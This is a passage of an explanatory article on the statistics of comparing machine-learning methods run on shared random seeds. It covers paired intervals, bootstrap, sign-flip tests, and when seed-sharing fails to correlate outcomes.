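Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and that basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. Sharma's evidence is that the gap in output between runs with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the gap between runs with different seeds. For wealth inequality, the same-seed gap was 50% to 70% as large.

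According to Sharma, pairing loses nothing when the correlation is zero. That is true of the variance, but a paired t-interval has fewer degrees of freedom and therefore a larger multiplier. With equal standard deviations, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds a minimum:

| Seeds | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, separate | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 0.58 |
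| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.080 | 2.018 | 0.06 |

When two methods are run on the same seeds, a bootstrap of the difference between them has to resample seeds and take both methods' scores for each seed drawn. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, warns that resampling the two methods separately would discard the covariance that the experiment was designed to measure.

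A sign-flip test is an alternative that doesn't assume normal scores. If the methods were equivalent, each seed's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher compares the observed mean difference with the means under every combination of signs. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this for language agents with eight paired seeds, which give 256 combinations. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five seeds it is 2/32, or 0.063, so the test can't reach the 5% level.

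### When a shared seed does not mean shared luck

Runs of two methods can be almost unrelated even when they start from the same seed. If one generator supplies all the random numbers, a larger network uses more of them for its initial weights, so every later draw for exploration or minibatches comes from a different point in the sequence. Even with identical networks, small differences may compound and soon make the runs diverge. Sharma expects weaker correlations when methods use the seed for different random processes, or when much of the randomness comes from sources the seed doesn't control, such as processor arithmetic.

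This also weakens one of the arguments for *TANDEM*'s design. Saleh Abadi and colleagues write that because all methods use seed 42, "no method is favored by its draw". But the methods have different networks and learning rules, so the same seed can give one method a lucky run and another an unlucky one. Sharing a training seed therefore may not put the methods on equal terms the way sharing test worlds does.

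The correlation can even be negative. Suppose that in the concert game, the agent that gets the first random draw tends to win its preferred concert, and that a new version of the code reverses the order in which the agents draw. On every seed where the first player used to earn 3, it would now earn 1, and vice versa. The correlation for that player's return would be −1, and the standard error of the difference would be 41% larger than with separate seeds. The team's total return would not change, because it is always 4.

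Sharma's correlations were all strongly positive, but they come from one simulator and two very similar versions of one method, so researchers have to measure the correlation for their own methods and for the score they report. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If two methods each fail on three of ten seeds, and the failures are independent, there is a 29% chance that no seed fails under both. In that case, the measured correlation would be about −0.43, although the true correlation is zero.

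A researcher who has already used shared seeds should analyse the differences seed by seed, whatever the correlation. The paired interval accounts for both positive and negative correlation, while an interval that ignores the pairing is too wide if the correlation is positive and too narrow if it is negative. Calculating both intervals and reporting the narrower one would make false positives more likely. If a pilot experiment suggests the correlation is near zero or negative, the main experiment can use separate seeds for each method.
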